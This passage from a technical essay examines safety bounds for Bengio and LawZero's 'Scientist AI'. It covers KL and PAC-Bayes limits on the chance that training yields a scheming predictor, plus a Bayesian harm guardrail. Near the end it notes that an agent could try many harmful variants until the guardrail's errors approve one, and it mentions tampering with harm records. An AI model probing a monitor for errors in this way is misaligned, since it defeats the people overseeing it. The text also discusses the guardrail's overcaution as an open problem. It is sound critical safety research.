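A change of measure, the tool behind PAC-Bayes bounds, suggests another way to limit the dangerous share. The following derivation is not in Bengio and colleagues' paper. Write ν for the distribution of trained predictors. As in the argument about hidden-goal networks, sorting predictors into dangerous and safe ones cannot increase the divergence, so kl(ν(B)||μ(B)) ≤ KL(ν||μ). The coin divergence kl(p||q) is at least p ln(1/q) − ln 2, because the entropy of a coin toss is at most ln 2. Solving for ν(B) gives

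$$\nu(B) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu) + \ln 2}{\ln\big(1/\mu(B)\big)}.$$

With a divergence of 2,000 nats and a dangerous share of e^(−10,000) at initialization, the limit is about 20 percent. This is surprisingly weak for such a rare set, but it is nearly the best possible, because the divergence is 1,999.5 nats if 80 percent of training runs end with a random safe predictor and 20 percent with a random dangerous one.

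This is because the KL divergence averages the log density ratio over training runs, so a few runs can have an enormous ratio. C_bad rules this out by limiting enrichment in every band. The table shows how much the limit on ν(B) depends on which quantity one can control, again with μ(B) = e^(−10,000).

| What one knows about training | Limit on the dangerous share |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 2,000 nats | 20% |
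| Rényi divergence of order 2 equal to 4,000 nats | e^(−3,000) |
| No predictor becomes more than e^2,000 times as likely | e^(−8,000) |

The table gives the Rényi value for Gaussians of equal width with a KL divergence of 2,000 nats. The distribution that training produces need not resemble a Gaussian, so the value for a real training process may differ.

Learning itself also adds to the KL divergence. A training process that moves every predictor to a low loss has a large divergence from initialization, whether or not it favors dangerous predictors. Loss bands avoid this increase, and applying the KL inequality within each band gives the same advantage.

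One could at least estimate the KL divergence. Averaging the log density ratio from Clerico and colleagues' formula over training runs gives the divergence between the trained and initial weight distributions, and the divergence between the corresponding distributions of predictors can't be larger. But for a million weights trained with momentum, the formula's penalty is so large that after one step the upper bound on the share of dangerous predictors would exceed 100 percent, even if their share at initialization were only e^(−10,000).

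### What the owner of one network can conclude

Both bounds limit the chance that a training run produces a dangerous predictor. The owner of a finished network has the result of one run, which is either dangerous or not. A limit of one in a million would be good reason for confidence in that network if the bound's assumptions held. A limit of 20 percent would allow one run in five to produce a dangerous network, and the owner could not tell from the bound whether theirs was one of them.

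The limit applies to a network that the owner has not selected from several. Choosing the most capable of 100 runs can make the chance of a dangerous network up to 100 times higher. The theorem also applies to each training step separately, so picking one of 1,000 checkpoints can raise the limit by a factor of 1,000, unless the rule for picking is part of the training process that the assumption covers.

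A limit on the share of dangerous runs can also weaken when the owner learns something about the network. Suppose at most one training run in 10,000 produces a dangerous network, and the owner's network has an odd habit that appears in one run in 1,000. All the dangerous runs could be among those with the habit, so up to 10 percent of the runs with the habit could be dangerous. An error certificate weakens on a small class of queries for the same reason.

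Testing the training process directly would avoid both constants. If 59 independent runs all produced safe predictors, the chance of a run producing a dangerous one would be at most 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But someone would have to recognize a dangerous predictor, and the definition of danger depends on P_n, which nobody can compute for realistic problems. An error certificate for the finished network is based on that network's measured behavior, but it limits average error rather than danger.

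LawZero's descriptions of the result differ in strength. *The Case for Scientist AI* concludes that the training "does not produce a schemer", which is more than the theorem establishes. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) more carefully calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It adds that the case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

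### A harm bound for a particular context

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), bounds the probability that a particular action causes harm under the true theory. It does this by finding the plausible theory under which harm is most likely. The bound uses the exact posterior, not a network that approximates it.

Suppose a countable list of theories includes the true one, which has prior probability p*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δp*, no matter how long the data sequence is or how the observations depend on each other. This holds because the inverse of that posterior probability does not increase on average when the true theory generates the data, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

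Now choose α below δp* and rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The combined probability is at most 1, so the true theory is always among those kept. For all times and all contexts x at once,

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau).$$

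In the drug example, α = 0.05 keeps both theories, so the bound is 60 percent, while the average is 6.9 percent. A guardrail that blocks risks above 10 percent would allow the drug if it used the average but block it if it used the bound.

This bound covers each individual query, which a PAC-Bayes certificate does not. The impossibility results for individual inputs do not apply to it because it assumes that the true theory has positive prior probability.

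This approach can be overly cautious. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and its prior probability is 2^(−1,000), then at δ = 0.05 a wrong theory with the same prior stays in the set until the data favor the true theory by about 696 nats. If observations are independent and each favors the true theory by 0.01 nats on average, removing the wrong theory takes about 70,000 observations. A wrong theory that differs from the true one only in situations absent from the data may never leave the set. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

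Keeping several theories can also be useful. One theory may describe when harm occurs, and another when someone records harm. Their predictions match as long as the records are correct, so a small enough α keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely reward rules. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent, and the computed limit was usually too low for actions whose true risk was 50 percent. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as the ordinary posterior average. A guarantee at 95 percent confidence would require α below 0.00005,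 well within the range where the guardrail rejected almost every action.

### Whether the true theory is among those considered

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note written for the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can check the bound's main assumption independently. To verify that the list contains the true theory, one would have to show that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is what the guarantee was supposed to provide. If the assumption fails, the note argues, nothing remains of the guarantee. (LessWrong's automated filter rejected the note as AI-assisted, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is correct.)

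The 2024 paper states the assumption explicitly. It also notes that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. This does not preserve the harm bound, because a theory can predict the observations well and still be wrong about harm. The paper suggests that future bounds might use partial theories, so that no single theory would have to describe everything correctly.

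In 2026, Bengio and colleagues defended the assumption on the grounds that their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model. Bengio similarly expects the set of all programs to include a correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive.

This answers only part of the objection. If a computer program can describe the world, that program has positive prior probability. But the best theory a human could conceive may still be false, and the theorem requires the true one. Even if the true theory is one of the programs, the trained inference network may give it almost no weight, which is the missing-mode problem again.

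*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that rescaling the probabilities of poor models to sum to 1 can hide the need for a new hypothesis. If one theory gives the data a probability of 10^(−50) and its only rival gives 10^(−53), equal priors lead to a posterior of 99.9 percent for the first, even if a third theory nobody considered would give 10^(−10). Posterior predictive checks, which compare the data with what the fitted theories would typically produce, can sometimes show that all the theories are inadequate. They cannot confirm that one is adequate, since a theory may fit all past data and fail in a new situation.

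A practical guardrail would also rely on an imperfect network to estimate the bound. The 2024 paper raises the question of how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit the network's errors. If the network wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful variants has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved.
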